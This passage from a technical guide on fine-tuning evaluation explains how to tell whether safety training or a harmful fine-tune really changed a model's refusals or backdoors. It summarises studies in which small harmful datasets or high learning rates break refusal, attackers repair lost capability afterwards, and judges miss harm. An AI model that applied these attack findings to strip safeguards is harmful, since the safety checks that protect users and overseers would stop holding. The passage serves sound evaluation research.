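They then changed the training loss to hold the first five tokens close to the original model, with only a weak constraint on the rest. After training on the same harmful examples, the rate was 4.6%, against 88.9% with the ordinary loss. They also trained the model on SAMSum, a harmless dataset of dialogue summaries:

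| | Summary score (ROUGE-1) | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.5 | 1.5% |
| Ordinary loss | 51.7 | 23.4% |
| First five tokens held in place | 50.1 | 3.2% |

Both trained models would pass a manipulation check with nearly equal scores, but only one kept most of its refusals. The difference came from where training could change the model's probabilities.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) offers an explanation for this pattern. Once a refusal has begun, the model already continues it predictably, so the late tokens have small gradients and safety training mostly changes the early ones. *SafeCOMM* (2025) found a similar pattern in models fine-tuned on telecom data. On unsafe prompts, these models differed strongly from versions without safety training in the first few tokens, but the difference shrank quickly after that.

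With *SAVeR²*, which trains models to reason about safety before they answer, KL on safety prompts stays high well into the reply. The team should therefore report KL separately for the first five tokens and for the rest of the reply, rather than assume the later tokens are irrelevant.

### Whether distance predicts what a model loses

The best evidence that distance predicts anything concerns forgetting, the loss of old abilities during new training. Shenfeld and colleagues pretrained a small network on images of digits and clothing, then fine-tuned it to tell odd digits from even ones by supervised training or reinforcement learning. They measured how much it forgot about clothing and fitted a quadratic curve to each possible predictor:

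| Measure of change | Share of variation in forgetting explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| KL(base‖tuned) on the new task | 0.96 |
| KL(tuned‖base) on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance between outputs | 0.80 |
| Weight change, three norms | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Activation change, two norms | 0.52 to 0.55 |

For Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct trained on mathematics, science or tool use, KL(base‖tuned) had an R² of 0.71 as a predictor of forgetting. The tests of forgetting covered general knowledge, common sense, truthfulness, coding and instruction following, but not refusal.

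*Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) included two safety datasets in its tests of forgetting, but it compared KL with the average result across all the tests. Reinforcement learning gave both low KL and little forgetting, as Shenfeld and colleagues would predict, but the overall correlation between KL(base‖tuned) and forgetting was only 0.52. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on its own correct answers to instruction-following tasks had a KL of 25.0 and lost an average of 3.0 points on other tests. When trained on its own correct answers to general-knowledge questions, it had a KL of 3.0 and lost 14.0 points. Differences in reply length may explain some of this. They are less likely to explain the results on an arithmetic task, where training on another model's answers gave slightly lower KL than training on the model's own answers (847 against 896) but a larger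 drop (29.5 points against 19.5).

In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two 3-billion-parameter models on mathematics and code with a penalty on KL from the starting model, and measured 112 alignment scores. The scores moved by an average of 4.68 percentage points with no penalty and 2.29 with the strongest penalty. Using an equivalence margin of five points, the researchers counted 32 scores as shifted without the penalty and 13 with it. The penalty reduced improvements as well as harm.

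The researchers set the penalty themselves, so this is better evidence that moving less changes alignment less than a correlation would be. Measuring distance still can't replace testing the behaviour. In the same study, sycophancy (agreeing with users against the evidence) got worse early in one run and then partly recovered, while the activations kept moving further from the base. Elcock and colleagues also measured shifts in activations related to particular behaviours, such as refusal and sycophancy, and found that these correlated with changes in the behaviour. The highest correlation was 0.95, which was not typical.

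Refusal can also collapse after very little training. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of several models on 100 harmless examples. Even when the examples were chosen to have gradients that conflicted least with safety, the models complied with more than 52% of harmful requests. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) cites experiments in which refusals fell sharply within five steps, and argues that safety does not decline smoothly with training time. Learning rate multiplied by steps, a common nominal measure of training intensity, is therefore a poor estimate of how far the model moved and an even poorer estimate of how much safety it lost.

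The choice of prompts also matters. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) rewrote the questions in 100 harmless question-and-answer pairs at four levels of suspiciousness and kept the answers. The original model refused 6% of the questions at the mildest level and 88% at the most suspicious. Training on the unaltered pairs barely changed the safety score, but the damage was greater with rewritten questions that the original model was more likely to refuse. A harmless answer to such a question trains the model directly against its tendency to refuse.

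KL divergence on the training task predicts general forgetting fairly well, but it has not been shown to predict lost refusals. A team studying refusal should measure KL on harmful requests.

### Readable traces of narrow fine-tuning

Activation differences can sometimes show what a model learned as well as how far it moved. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied 33 model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have an unusual property. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had become misaligned after training on bad advice, six had been trained to hide a secret word in a guessing game, and one had developed a preference for cats after training on lists of numbers. The underlying models had 1 billion to 32 billion parameters.

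The researchers ran 10,000 ordinary texts unrelated to the fine-tuning data through each tuned model and its base. At each of the first five token positions, they averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations across the texts. They then used a tool called Patchscope to translate each averaged difference into a list of tokens. Depending on the models, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the fine-tuning topic. Adding the amplified difference to the tuned model's activations made it write text resembling the training data.

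Minder and colleagues tested how useful the activation results were by giving them to an agent built on GPT-5 and asking it to work out what each model had learned. With five prompts to try on the models, the agent identified the broad objective in 91% of cases. An agent without the activation results identified it in 39%, even with 50 prompts.

The insurance team could use this as a manipulation check. If the differences on unrelated web text translate into "policy" and "claim", the training changed the model and the team loaded the right weights. The model doesn't have to improve on the training task, so the check could in principle help where the model's behavior already matches the labels.

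This method is much less useful when it finds no trace. Minder and colleagues think the traces are a form of overfitting, in which the model learns to always encode a topic because every training example shares it. Replacing the part of the activations that carries the trace with the base model's version made the tuned models worse at predicting their training data. Mixing in one ordinary text for every ten training documents weakened the traces considerably, and with equal amounts the agents could no longer identify the objective. The models still learned the false facts, though less thoroughly in some cases. Broad chat training left little or no trace. Polite answers to varied questions resemble broad chat data, so a team that finds no trace after using them to train away a backdoor can't conclude that the training failed. A trace about insurance also isn't evidence either way about refusal.

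### Calibrating the numbers

A KL of 0.03 or a weight change of 0.8% means little by itself. The team needs to know how far apart two runs end up when they differ only in their random seed, and how far a known-positive run moves. These are invented figures for the insurance study:

| Comparison | Relative weight change | KL per reply, insurance questions | KL over first five tokens, harmful requests |
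|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance run and base | 0.8% | 45 nats | 0.03 nats |
| Two insurance runs, different seeds | 1.1% | 12 nats | 0.02 nats |
| Known-positive run and base | 0.6% | 9 nats | 2.4 nats |

The insurance run changed the model substantially, moving the weights further than the run that broke refusal and changing the insurance answers far more than a new seed did. But on harmful requests, the openings of its replies shifted barely more than they differ between two seeds, so the training hardly affected them. If KL over the rest of those replies is just as small, a faulty scoring script isn't the reason for the null result, because the replies hardly changed. More likely, insurance data is too narrow to affect refusal, or would do so only at a higher strength.

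Seed comparisons work less well for weights. Two perpendicular updates of 0.8% are 1.1% apart, even if both models behave the same. Perpendicular updates are quite likely with LoRA, because each seed initializes the A matrix with different random numbers.

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, used this kind of calibration on Qwen3.5-9B, a model that can reason before it answers. He trained copies on 6,000 medical questions and varied the share of subtly harmful answers from none to all. For each copy, he measured how far the activations had moved along directions associated with particular traits, and expressed that movement as a percentage of the shift in the all-harmful copy. He used the difference between two seeds as the noise floor.

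The activation shift grew steadily with the share of harmful answers in the training data, but the model's behaviour did not seem to change with it. At 75% harmful, the share of aligned answers on questions about self-interest was 1.2 points lower than in a copy trained only on correct advice, which is within the noise. When Kaplan switched off the model's reasoning, the gap was 30.4 points. The activation shift reflected a real change that the ordinary test missed. It was informative here because he measured movement in directions tied to the traits. Total distance would have been harder to interpret.

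When a backdoor that triggers insults survives training on polite answers, KL is most useful when measured on prompts that contain the trigger. If KL on those prompts is no larger than it is between two seeds, the training did not affect the backdoor, so its survival is not evidence that it resists removal. If KL is large and the model still writes insults, the training did change its response to the trigger, but possibly only by making different insults more likely.

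## Raising the training strength until something changes

After the distance measurements, the insurance team was still unsure whether its data was too narrow to affect refusal or its run was too weak. The team can investigate by repeating the run at increasing strengths until refusal changes or the model stops working.

### How to run the sweep

The learning rate is usually the best setting to raise, because raising it takes no extra computing, whereas running ten times as many steps takes ten times as much. The team starts at a rate so low that the model learns nothing about insurance, then roughly triples it for each new run. Every run starts from the original model and uses the same data, number of steps and schedule.

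After each run the team measures insurance accuracy, general ability and harmful compliance. It stops when compliance moves or general ability collapses, and it should define both in advance so that it can't stop wherever the result looks best. Suppose it counts a rise of more than five percentage points as a change in compliance. It counts the loss of more than a tenth of the original score on MMLU, the general knowledge benchmark, as capability collapse. These are invented results:

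| Learning rate | Insurance accuracy | MMLU | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 41% | 68% | 2% |
| 0.000001 | 41% | 68% | 2% |
| 0.000003 | 44% | 68% | 2% |
| 0.00001 | 55% | 68% | 2% |
| 0.00003 | 67% | 68% | 1.5% |
| 0.0001 (original run) | 73% | 67% | 2% |
| 0.0003 | 75% | 66% | 3.5% |
| 0.001 | 74% | 63% | 19% |

Insurance accuracy had almost levelled off by the original rate of 0.0001, so a team that chose its learning rate by task performance would have had no reason to go higher. Refusal broke down at ten times that rate, in a model that had lost only five of its 68 points on MMLU. The 3.5% at 0.0003 is seven harmful replies instead of four, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Before reporting the rate at which refusal broke down, the team should repeat the last two levels with other random seeds and try a rate between them.

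Rosati and colleagues give the same rule for testing safeguards in *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*. They recommend sweeping the learning rate from "a rate that is too low for any learning" to one "high enough to ruin stability", where stability means that the model still does harmless tasks about as well as before. They also recommend a large dataset and many passes through it. Their own demonstration fell well short. They tried four learning rates between 0.00001 and 0.0001, settled on 0.00008 and trained for a single pass through 300 examples. They concede that much longer runs would be needed to show even "weak resistance", meaning that an attacker must train for at least some given number of steps to make the model harmful. They think that showing "strong resistance", where no number of steps is enough, probably requires a theoretical proof. A sweep can't establish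 it, because an attacker could always train for longer than the sweep did.

MMLU is a convenient but lenient measure of general ability. *Alignment drift*, a set of informal working notes for engineers new to model organisms, treats a steady MMLU score as necessary but not sufficient evidence that a model still works. It suggests also asking the model which answer common-sense morality favours, or what its developers would want. If the model still answers these questions correctly but behaves worse, the training has probably changed its behaviour rather than its understanding.

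Safety scores from a collapsed model, such as the one that wrote gibberish in Rosati and colleagues' demonstration, are not evidence that the training worked or failed. A collapsed model with a backdoor may stop writing insults because it can no longer write sentences, and researchers could mistake that for removal of the backdoor. The upper bound of the sweep is therefore the training strength at which the model's capabilities collapse.

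### The top dose in toxicology

Toxicologists must also decide how much of a chemical to give before they accept that it does no harm. OECD's *Mammalian Erythrocyte Micronucleus Test* (2016) is an international guideline for one test of chromosome damage. A laboratory doses rodents with the chemical, then counts how many of their immature red blood cells contain micronuclei, which are small bodies made of stray chromosome material.

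The top dose should be the highest that the animals can tolerate for the length of the study. It may reduce their weight, but it should not kill them or cause severe suffering. If the chemical shows no toxicity, the laboratory can stop at a fixed limit of 2,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight per day for treatment lasting less than 14 days, or 1,000 for longer treatment. A full study needs at least three dose levels, generally a factor of two apart and never more than a factor of four. Tripling the learning rate is within that spacing.

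The guideline addresses a problem similar to capability collapse. A laboratory may choose a top dose that is toxic to the bone marrow, where red blood cells form, and that cuts the proportion of immature red blood cells by more than half. But if the laboratory scores the cells by microscope, the proportion should not fall below 20% of its level in untreated animals. The test looks for damage in these immature cells, so a dose that destroys too many of them undermines the measurement.

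OECD does not accept a result as clearly negative unless the chemical reached the bone marrow, even if the dose was high enough and micronuclei did not increase. The laboratory can show this by measuring the chemical in the blood or by finding a drop in immature cells. FDA's *S2(R1) Genotoxicity Testing and Data Interpretation for Pharmaceuticals Intended for Human Use* (2012) applies the same principle to new drugs. Negative results from suitable animal tests, usually two, are generally enough to show no significant genetic risk, provided the developer demonstrates exposure.

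The nearest equivalent of exposure in fine-tuning is the distance from the base model on the prompts that matter. The comparison is inexact because a laboratory can measure a chemical in the blood separately from any damage it does, whereas a large shift in a model's output probabilities on harmful requests may already be the damage. If the shift is tiny, the team still can't tell whether the training failed to act on refusal or acted on refusal, which resisted the change. A better score on unseen insurance questions shows that the training affected the model, but not that it acted on refusal, just as finding a chemical in an animal doesn't show that it reached the marrow.

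The FDA also advises developers to run the standard bacterial mutation test on antibiotics that are highly toxic to the test bacteria, because mutations can appear at lower, less toxic concentrations. For a similar reason, a fine-tuning sweep should not begin near the highest training strength. A team that tries only one very high learning rate may ruin the model and never learn that refusal would have failed at a third of that rate.

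### Strengthening an attack until it succeeds

Research on adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a model err, produced many false nulls. A team would propose a defence for an image classifier, attack it, and report that the classifier resisted the attack. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (Brendel, Rauber and colleagues, 2019) reports that researchers later found almost all the published defences ineffective. The original attacks had failed to find the small alterations that would fool the model, sometimes because they used poorly chosen settings or too few steps.

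The error could be large. Brendel and colleagues list a defence called distillation, whose developers claimed 99.06% accuracy under attack on images of handwritten digits. The best outside evaluation measured 3.6%. For another defence, which trains the classifier on adversarial examples, the claim was 89.62% and the best outside evaluation measured 88.42%. Some defences survive stronger attacks, so strengthening the attack can also identify the ones that work.

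*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) advises researchers to plot an attack's success against the amount of alteration they allow, and to extend the plot until the attack always succeeds. With no limit on alteration, the attack must eventually succeed, because the attacker can replace a picture of a dog with a picture of a cat. If it still fails, the researchers have applied it incorrectly. They should also double the number of attack steps to see whether success increases, and choose the stronger setting when in doubt. For an attack with no limit, the useful result is how much alteration it needed. Similarly, a fine-tuning team should report the training strength at which refusal broke and the state of the model at that point.

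This guarantee holds only for some fine-tuning data. If a team trains a model on harmful requests with compliant answers, enough training ought to produce compliance, so a failure suggests a bug. Training on insurance questions may never change the model's refusals. The model may collapse first, and that can be a real finding.

### What the team can claim when the sweep ends

If refusal changes while the model still works, as in the table, the original null result holds only below a certain training strength. The team can report that with 100 steps of this data, measured compliance stayed within five points of its starting value at learning rates up to 0.0003 and rose to 19% at 0.001. It can't claim that refusal is robust to insurance data in general, but it now knows that its requests and scoring script can detect a 17-point rise.

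Suppose instead that compliance is still 2% at a learning rate of 0.001, and that at 0.003 MMLU falls to 27%, close to the 25% expected from guessing on four-choice questions. The team can then claim that it found no learning rate at which this training changed refusal and left the model usable. That is the strongest null result a sweep can provide, but it applies only to this data, method and number of steps. Because the sweep never changed the safety score, the team still needs a known-positive run.

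The team should check how the model collapsed. If the loss shoots up in the first few steps and never recovers, the run has diverged, and raising the learning rate more gradually at the start may fix it. If refusal and general ability both fail between learning rates of 0.001 and 0.003, the team should try rates in between, because one may have failed at a much lower learning rate than the other.

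The sweep may also end with refusal and general ability both intact, usually because the team ran out of time or money. The team can then claim only that neither changed up to the highest strength it tried. Toxicologists accept a negative result at a fixed limit dose, but fine-tuning has no agreed limit, so the team has to state its own and show that the training affected the model. If a learning rate that should wreck any model leaves everything unchanged, the most likely explanation is a mistake such as scoring the original weights.

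### When the learning rate decides the result

A research note on behaviour-compatible training provides evidence that standard learning rates can produce false nulls. It examines when training a model on prompts where it already behaves well also removes an unwanted "attack behaviour" that the model shows only on other prompts.

Most of the experiments used Qwen 235B, a large open-weight model, and harmless stand-ins for misbehaviour. In one, the prompt told the model to mention elephants if a flag was set to 0 and cats otherwise. The researchers trained it only on prompts with the flag at 0, where it already mentioned elephants, and tested whether it would start mentioning elephants when the flag was 1. In another, a Spanish prompt told the model to answer in Spanish or English depending on a flag, and the researchers trained it only on the case where it answered in Spanish. Other settings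 involved capital letters, informal language and speaking like a child. One setting used a smaller Qwen model and tested reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly. That model did not reliably cheat when told to, so this setting is only partly comparable to the others.

The training answers usually came from GPT-4o-mini. The researchers trained rank-8 LoRA matrices using the Adam optimiser, a batch size of 32 and learning rates from 0.00003 to 0.001. For each setting, they compared a high rate with one 6 to 30 times lower. They had expected a run at a tenth of the rate to need at most about ten times as many steps. But when learning rate times steps was equal, the high-rate runs removed much more of the attack behaviour. For this comparison, they chose high-rate models that had lost less than 10% of their MMLU score.

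To measure the gap, they recorded how many steps each high-rate run took to bring the attack behaviour down to 50% of replies, and how long they had trained at the low rate. The comparison amounts to a ratio:

$$R = \frac{\eta_{\text{low}} \times S_{\text{low}}}{\eta_{\text{high}} \times S_{\text{high}}}$$

Here η is the learning rate, S_high is the number of steps to the 50% mark at the high rate, and S_low is the full length of the low-rate run. If only the product of learning rate and steps mattered, the low-rate run would reach 50% at R = 1. The reported values of R range from 4 to 56, and the low-rate runs had still not reached 50%. The true gap is therefore larger, and some of those runs might never have removed the behaviour.

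One sentence in the note reverses this result and gives the high rates the larger product. The researchers must have swapped "high" and "low". They define the comparison as steps to the 50% mark for high rates against maximum steps for low rates, and they describe low-rate runs that failed after 6 to 50 times the expected number of steps. Their advice to try rates about ten times higher than standard also makes sense only if the low-rate runs were less efficient.

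The gap is more convincing in some settings than in others. When the researchers ran various settings ten times each with different random seeds, the number of steps to the 50% mark varied a lot, so they adopted tentative error bars of a factor of four. Noise could therefore explain a gap of 4 but not a gap of 56.

High rates did cost the models some ability. The researchers tested the first version of each model that had lost the attack behaviour at a rate of 0.0005 or more, using olympiad problems for reasoning and two benchmarks for following instructions. Scores fell in many of the settings. But a little further training on the affected benchmark, with as few as 40 correct answers from the original model or a weaker trusted one, often restored most of the performance. In the elephant experiment this took ten steps of four olympiad answers each. The attack behaviour mostly stayed away.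 (The note actually has "without decreasing the attack behavior", but the danger was that it would increase.)

The researchers conclude that the high rate had suppressed the abilities rather than erased them. If so, capability collapse is a less reliable upper bound on training strength than it seems. An attacker who strips a model's safeguards by training at a high rate, or a developer who removes a backdoor that way, could repair the damage afterwards. A team whose sweep ends in collapse should try a short repair and then score safety again.

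The losses also raise a doubt about the main result. The attack behaviour in these settings is obeying an instruction in the prompt, such as to mention cats when the flag is 1, and a model that has become worse at following instructions will do this less, whatever it has learned about elephants. The successful repairs are evidence against this explanation but don't rule it out, particularly where the repair used olympiad problems. The size of the gap also may not carry over to backdoors, which come from earlier training rather than the prompt. The sleeper-agent replication on Llama models provides more direct evidence about learning rates and backdoors.

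### Why more steps at a low rate are not enough

Suppose a learning rate of 0.0005 removes a behaviour in 100 steps. A team using 0.00005 might train for 1,000 steps and think it had matched that run. But the behaviour would still be there after 4,000 steps with a gap of 4, and after 56,000 steps with a gap of 56, which is about 1.8 million examples in batches of 32. Few teams would train for that long before reporting that the behaviour had survived.

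A simple calculation suggests one possible reason for the gap. Suppose every step moves the weights a distance equal to the learning rate. If all S steps point in the same direction, the model travels a distance of ηS, and ten times as many steps make up for a tenth of the rate. If the steps point in random directions, they mostly cancel and the typical distance is only η√S. To travel as far at a rate N times lower, a run then needs S′ steps, where

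$$\eta\sqrt{S'} = N\eta\sqrt{S} \quad\Rightarrow\quad S' = N^2 S$$

For a learning rate ten times lower, this means 100 times as many steps and ten times the product of learning rate and steps. Behaviour-compatible training may be closer to the random case, because a model that already agrees with the labels gets few consistent corrections. If so, the calculation predicts gaps of 6 to 30 for the pairs of rates in the note, roughly what the researchers found. But they didn't test this explanation, and two models that have drifted equally far may behave differently.

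It's also possible that the low-rate run settles into a state where it fits the labels but still shows the attack behaviour on other prompts. Even many more steps at that rate would then change very little, but a higher learning rate might push the model out of that state.

The team has to vary the learning rate, because doubling the number of steps at one rate doesn't show what a higher rate would have done. The doubling, which Carlini and colleagues recommend for attacks, is still worth doing at each rate to check whether the safety score has stopped changing.

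### Whether extreme training is relevant

One objection to the sweep is that nobody would train a real model this way. *Alignment drift* gives 0.00002 as an example of a reasonable learning rate, and refusal in the insurance table broke down at 0.001, fifty times that rate. (The difference is partly due to method, since LoRA runs often use higher rates than full-weight training.) If the insurer will never fine-tune at 0.001, a failure at that rate may seem irrelevant to whether its product is safe.

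A rule from Carlini and colleagues supports part of this objection: researchers who propose a defence should state what it protects against, and critics should attack it within those limits. An attack outside them can be important and useful research, but it doesn't refute the claim. If the insurance team claims only that its standard recipe leaves refusal intact, the 19% result at 0.001 doesn't make that claim false.

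The high-rate run still shows that insurance data can change refusal in this model and that the test can detect the change. It also bounds the null result, since refusal held at a rate of 0.0003 and had failed by 0.001. That margin of three to ten times the planned rate is reassuring if the developer controls every training run, but much less so if customers will choose their own settings.

The objection is weak for claims about deliberate attacks. Carlini and colleagues point out that few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000. Raising the learning rate takes no extra compute, and an attacker with a copy of the weights can try as many rates as they like. The objection is also weak for claims that a backdoor resists removal. A developer who knew that a higher rate would remove the backdoor, and that 40 examples might restore most of what the model lost, would have good reason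 to use that rate.

The opposite mistake is to treat the forced change as a prediction of what ordinary training will do. The headline "insurance data breaks refusal" would be accurate for the run at 0.001 but misleading about the run the insurer plans, where compliance stayed at 2%. To estimate the effect of ordinary training, the team still has to run it and test the model on enough harmful requests to detect a small rise in compliance.

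## Checking that the safety test could have registered a change

The insurance team's sweep showed that its test could register a rise in harmful compliance from 2% to 19%, but not whether it would have registered a rise to 5%. A manipulation check can't settle this, because it measures only whether the training worked. The team needs a case where it knows the model's safety changed, so it can see whether the score changes too.

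### A known-positive run through the same pipeline

The team first picks training that earlier studies have found to change the outcome. This is easy for refusal, since Qi and colleagues needed only 100 harmful examples and six training steps to make Llama-2-7B-Chat comply with most harmful requests. The team trains a fresh copy of its own base model on such data, then saves and loads the copy exactly as it did the insurance model. It sends the copy the same 200 requests, with the same sampling settings and length limit, and runs the same script. It should decide beforehand what score counts as success, say 50%.

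If the score stays low, reading 20 of the replies will usually show why. If the script counted harmful replies as refusals, the script is probably at fault. If the replies are real refusals, the training failed or someone loaded the wrong weights. Any shortcut, such as loading the second model by hand, could hide an error that affected the first model.

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, used a known-positive run when studying whether Qwen3-8B could learn to solve new math problems by training on its own answers. Three forms of self-training improved the model on at most two of the 22 problems that it originally almost never solved. That alone could have meant the test was poor at detecting improvement. But when they trained the model on a stronger model's answers, with matched data and the same evaluation, it improved on 8 to 11 of those problems.

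They also sent an untrained copy of the model through the pipeline twice. With one answer scored per problem, it seemed to stop solving nine of 200 problems and start solving six others, mostly because the server processed requests in batches. A safety team also needs this negative control to learn how much its score varies when the model hasn't changed.

### The same training on an unprotected model

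When developers claim that a safeguard withstands harmful fine-tuning, they should run the same attack on a model without the safeguard. Both models get the same data, learning rate and number of steps, and the same test afterwards. If the unprotected model also keeps refusing, the attack was too weak or the test could not detect its effect, so the protected model's score is not evidence for the safeguard.

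The two models should differ only in the safeguard. Carlini and colleagues point out that defences usually come with other changes to the model. They suggest removing the protective parts, keeping the other changes and attacking again. If the model still looks robust, the other changes are probably interfering with the attack. If the safeguard has a strength setting, turning it down should make the model vulnerable.

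This control is incomplete because a scorer that detects the unprotected model's harmful replies may miss the protected model's, which can look quite different.

### Planting a case with a known answer

A known-positive run depends on a prediction that the training will change safety. Researchers can avoid relying on that prediction by using a planted case, in which they build in the right answer. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) describes a test of this kind that exposes weak attacks on image classifiers. The test modifies the classifier so that an adversarial example is guaranteed to exist, then checks whether the attack finds it.

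They start with a clean image and a limit on how far the attack may alter it. They generate random variants of the image, some well inside the limit and some exactly on it, and run them through every layer of the defended network except the last. They then train a new last layer to put the clean image and the inner variants in one class and the variants on the limit in the other. If the new layer can't separate them perfectly, they skip the image. If it can, every variant on the limit is an adversarial example, because it is a permitted alteration that changes the classifier's answer. Finally, they run the original attack on the modified network and record the share of images for which it succeeds, which must be at least 0.95 for the attack to pass.

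The original attacks on 11 of 13 published defences failed the test. One scored 0.04, and the researchers traced this to a bug that changed the network's behaviour during the attack. They fixed the bug and raised the number of attack steps from 20 to 75. The attack then scored 1.0, and the real defence's accuracy under attack fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

Two flawed evaluations passed the test. In one, the attack worked, but its users had set it to move images away from the classifier's prediction instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected a mistake. The test could not detect this error because the modified classifier never makes mistakes on clean images. In the other, the planted example was so easy to find that random guessing succeeded more than 75% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore recommend starting with the hardest version of the test, making it easier until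 the attack nearly always succeeds, and then checking that random guessing does much worse.

To test the scorer, a fine-tuning team can write 30 harmful and 30 harmless replies in the tuned model's style, plant them in the real batch and count how many the scorer mislabels. To test the prompts as well, the team can train a copy of the model to misbehave in a known situation and check whether the safety test brings out the behaviour. Planted replies can't reveal that the team loaded the wrong model, so they don't replace a known-positive run.

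### Scores at the limit and judges that miss harm

A score near 0% or 100% has little room to move in one direction. The team can add requests that the original model refuses only some of the time, or use a finer measure. *GradShield* (2026) measures refusal from the model's raw scores for the first token of the reply, where "I" usually opens a refusal and "Sure" opens compliance. This measure can change even while every reply is still a refusal.

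Scorers also make errors. If p is the true share of harmful replies, s the share of them that the scorer catches, and f the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags, the reported rate is

$$p_{\text{score}} = s\,p + f\,(1-p)$$

and a true change of Δp appears as (s − f)Δp. With s = 0.4 and f = 0.02, a rise of ten points looks like 3.8.

Worse, fine-tuning may change s, the share of harmful answers the test detects, as it would with the script that counts "consult a professional" as a refusal. If s falls from 0.9 to 0.3 and f, the share of harmless answers wrongly counted as harmful, is zero, the true rate of harmful answers could triple from 2% to 6% and the score would be 1.8% before and after fine-tuning.

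Scoring is usually weakest on partial compliance. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) rejects rule-based scoring as inadequate for soft refusals, partial help and compliance that follows a safety warning. Language-model judges handle these cases better but have weaknesses of their own. In *UDHRBench* (2026), which compares judges with human labels on human-rights questions, a judge called Fanar missed 14 to 20 violations for every reply it wrongly flagged. Giving it examples reduced this to about five. One judge's built-in safety filter blocked it from assessing a disproportionate share of the misaligned replies. If a pipeline drops replies that have no verdict, such a filter lowers the measured rate of harm.

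*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tested automatic judges against human labels for 6,642 replies, on a five-level scale that counts partial compliance as harmful. Across different models and attacks, the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. But people labelled only replies that another automatic judge had already flagged, so the audit provides little evidence about how much harm judges miss. Missed harm is the error that matters most for a null result, and a team can estimate it by having people read a random sample of the replies that the scorer marked safe.

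### Behaviour that appears only on prompts like the training data

Even a perfect judge can't find a behaviour that the test prompts never bring out. According to *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026), a Llama-8B model looked safer on the SORRY-Bench benchmark after fine-tuning on school mathematics, but less safe on BeaverTails-Intent.

Fine-tuned models can also tie what they learn to features of the training prompts, which some researchers call conditionalization. This effect complicates the results on inoculation prompting, which Wichers and colleagues tested. In this technique, the training prompt explicitly asks for the bad behaviour. The test usually leaves that prompt out, so the prompts change more between training and testing for the treated model than for an untreated one.

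A follow-up study examined seven inoculation setups and found that irrelevant training prompts could also suppress what a model had learned. In one setup, training on insecure code made a model behave badly on unrelated questions, an effect of narrow training called emergent misalignment. The misalignment fell substantially when the researchers merely trained with Qwen's default system prompt and tested with "You are a helpful assistant." They concluded that conditionalization explains part of inoculation's apparent benefit, but they couldn't determine how much. However, irrelevant prompts strengthened the learned habits in a setup that taught Spanish and capital letters, and most results came from a single training seed.

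Conditionalization has undermined at least one published null result. The original study of emergent misalignment found no misalignment in models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on the same data with seven seeds. Misalignment was again near zero on the standard questions, but it averaged 7.1% when they wrapped the questions in text about preparing materials for a class. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same wrapper, so the wrapper alone wasn't responsible. In GPT-4o the rate was only 0.3%, so the effect depends on the model.

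A team can accidentally train a model whose misalignment depends partly on the system prompt. In one small project, a researcher fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 10,000 ordinary helpful conversations to make a well-behaved control. The software silently added "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud" to the system prompt of every training example. In later tests, about 5% of the model's answers were misaligned with that sentence in the prompt and about 2% without it. The original model gave no misaligned answers either way. Two more training runs with different seeds produced similar gaps.

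Those rates leave out incoherent answers, which were more common with the sentence present. When the researcher counted every answer, the gap shrank from 2.9 points to 1.7. On the eight standard questions for emergent misalignment, the gap was 0.04 points. Nearly all of the overall gap came from 18 practical questions the researcher had written, on topics such as borrowing to buy shares. Nobody had validated those questions, so the size of the effect is uncertain. A team that used only the standard eight would have found no sign that the sentence mattered.

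The insurance team should therefore test its model with and without the system prompt used in training, and should phrase some of the harmful requests as insurance queries.

### What size of change a null result excludes

Suppose a model gives no harmful answers to 100 requests. If its true rate is p, the chance of that is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. For n requests,

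$$p_{\text{upper}} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 100 requests the bound is 2.95%, so a clean score is compatible with one harmful answer in every 34.

In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) uses the same reasoning to plan tests. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful answer, a team needs 299 prompts if the true rate is 1% and about 3,000 if it is 0.1%. Finding no harmful answers on 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench benchmark, hardly distinguishes a rate of 0.1% from one of 0.05%. A more sensitive scoring rule can help more than extra prompts. If counting partial compliance raises the rate under test from 0.1% to 1%, 299 prompts are enough. These figures assume that the prompts are roughly independent, so 20 requests reworded ten times each give much less information than 200 different ones.

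Fine-tuning studies usually compare two rates, which is harder. If harmful answers rise from two in 200 to four in 200, the difference is one percentage point. The usual formula gives a 95% interval of roughly −1.4 to 3.4 points, but it is unreliable for such small counts. Newcombe's method gives about −1.8 to 4.1. Many researchers would report no significant change, but harmful compliance may have more than quadrupled. Small tests can also produce false alarms. In Xu and colleagues' study, an undersized test made self-training appear to lower the model's refusal rate by ten points.

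Equivalence testing requires evidence that any change is small. As *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains, researchers choose and justify the equivalence margin before they see the data, then check whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside it. The interval is 90% because the procedure uses two one-sided tests, each with a 5% error rate.

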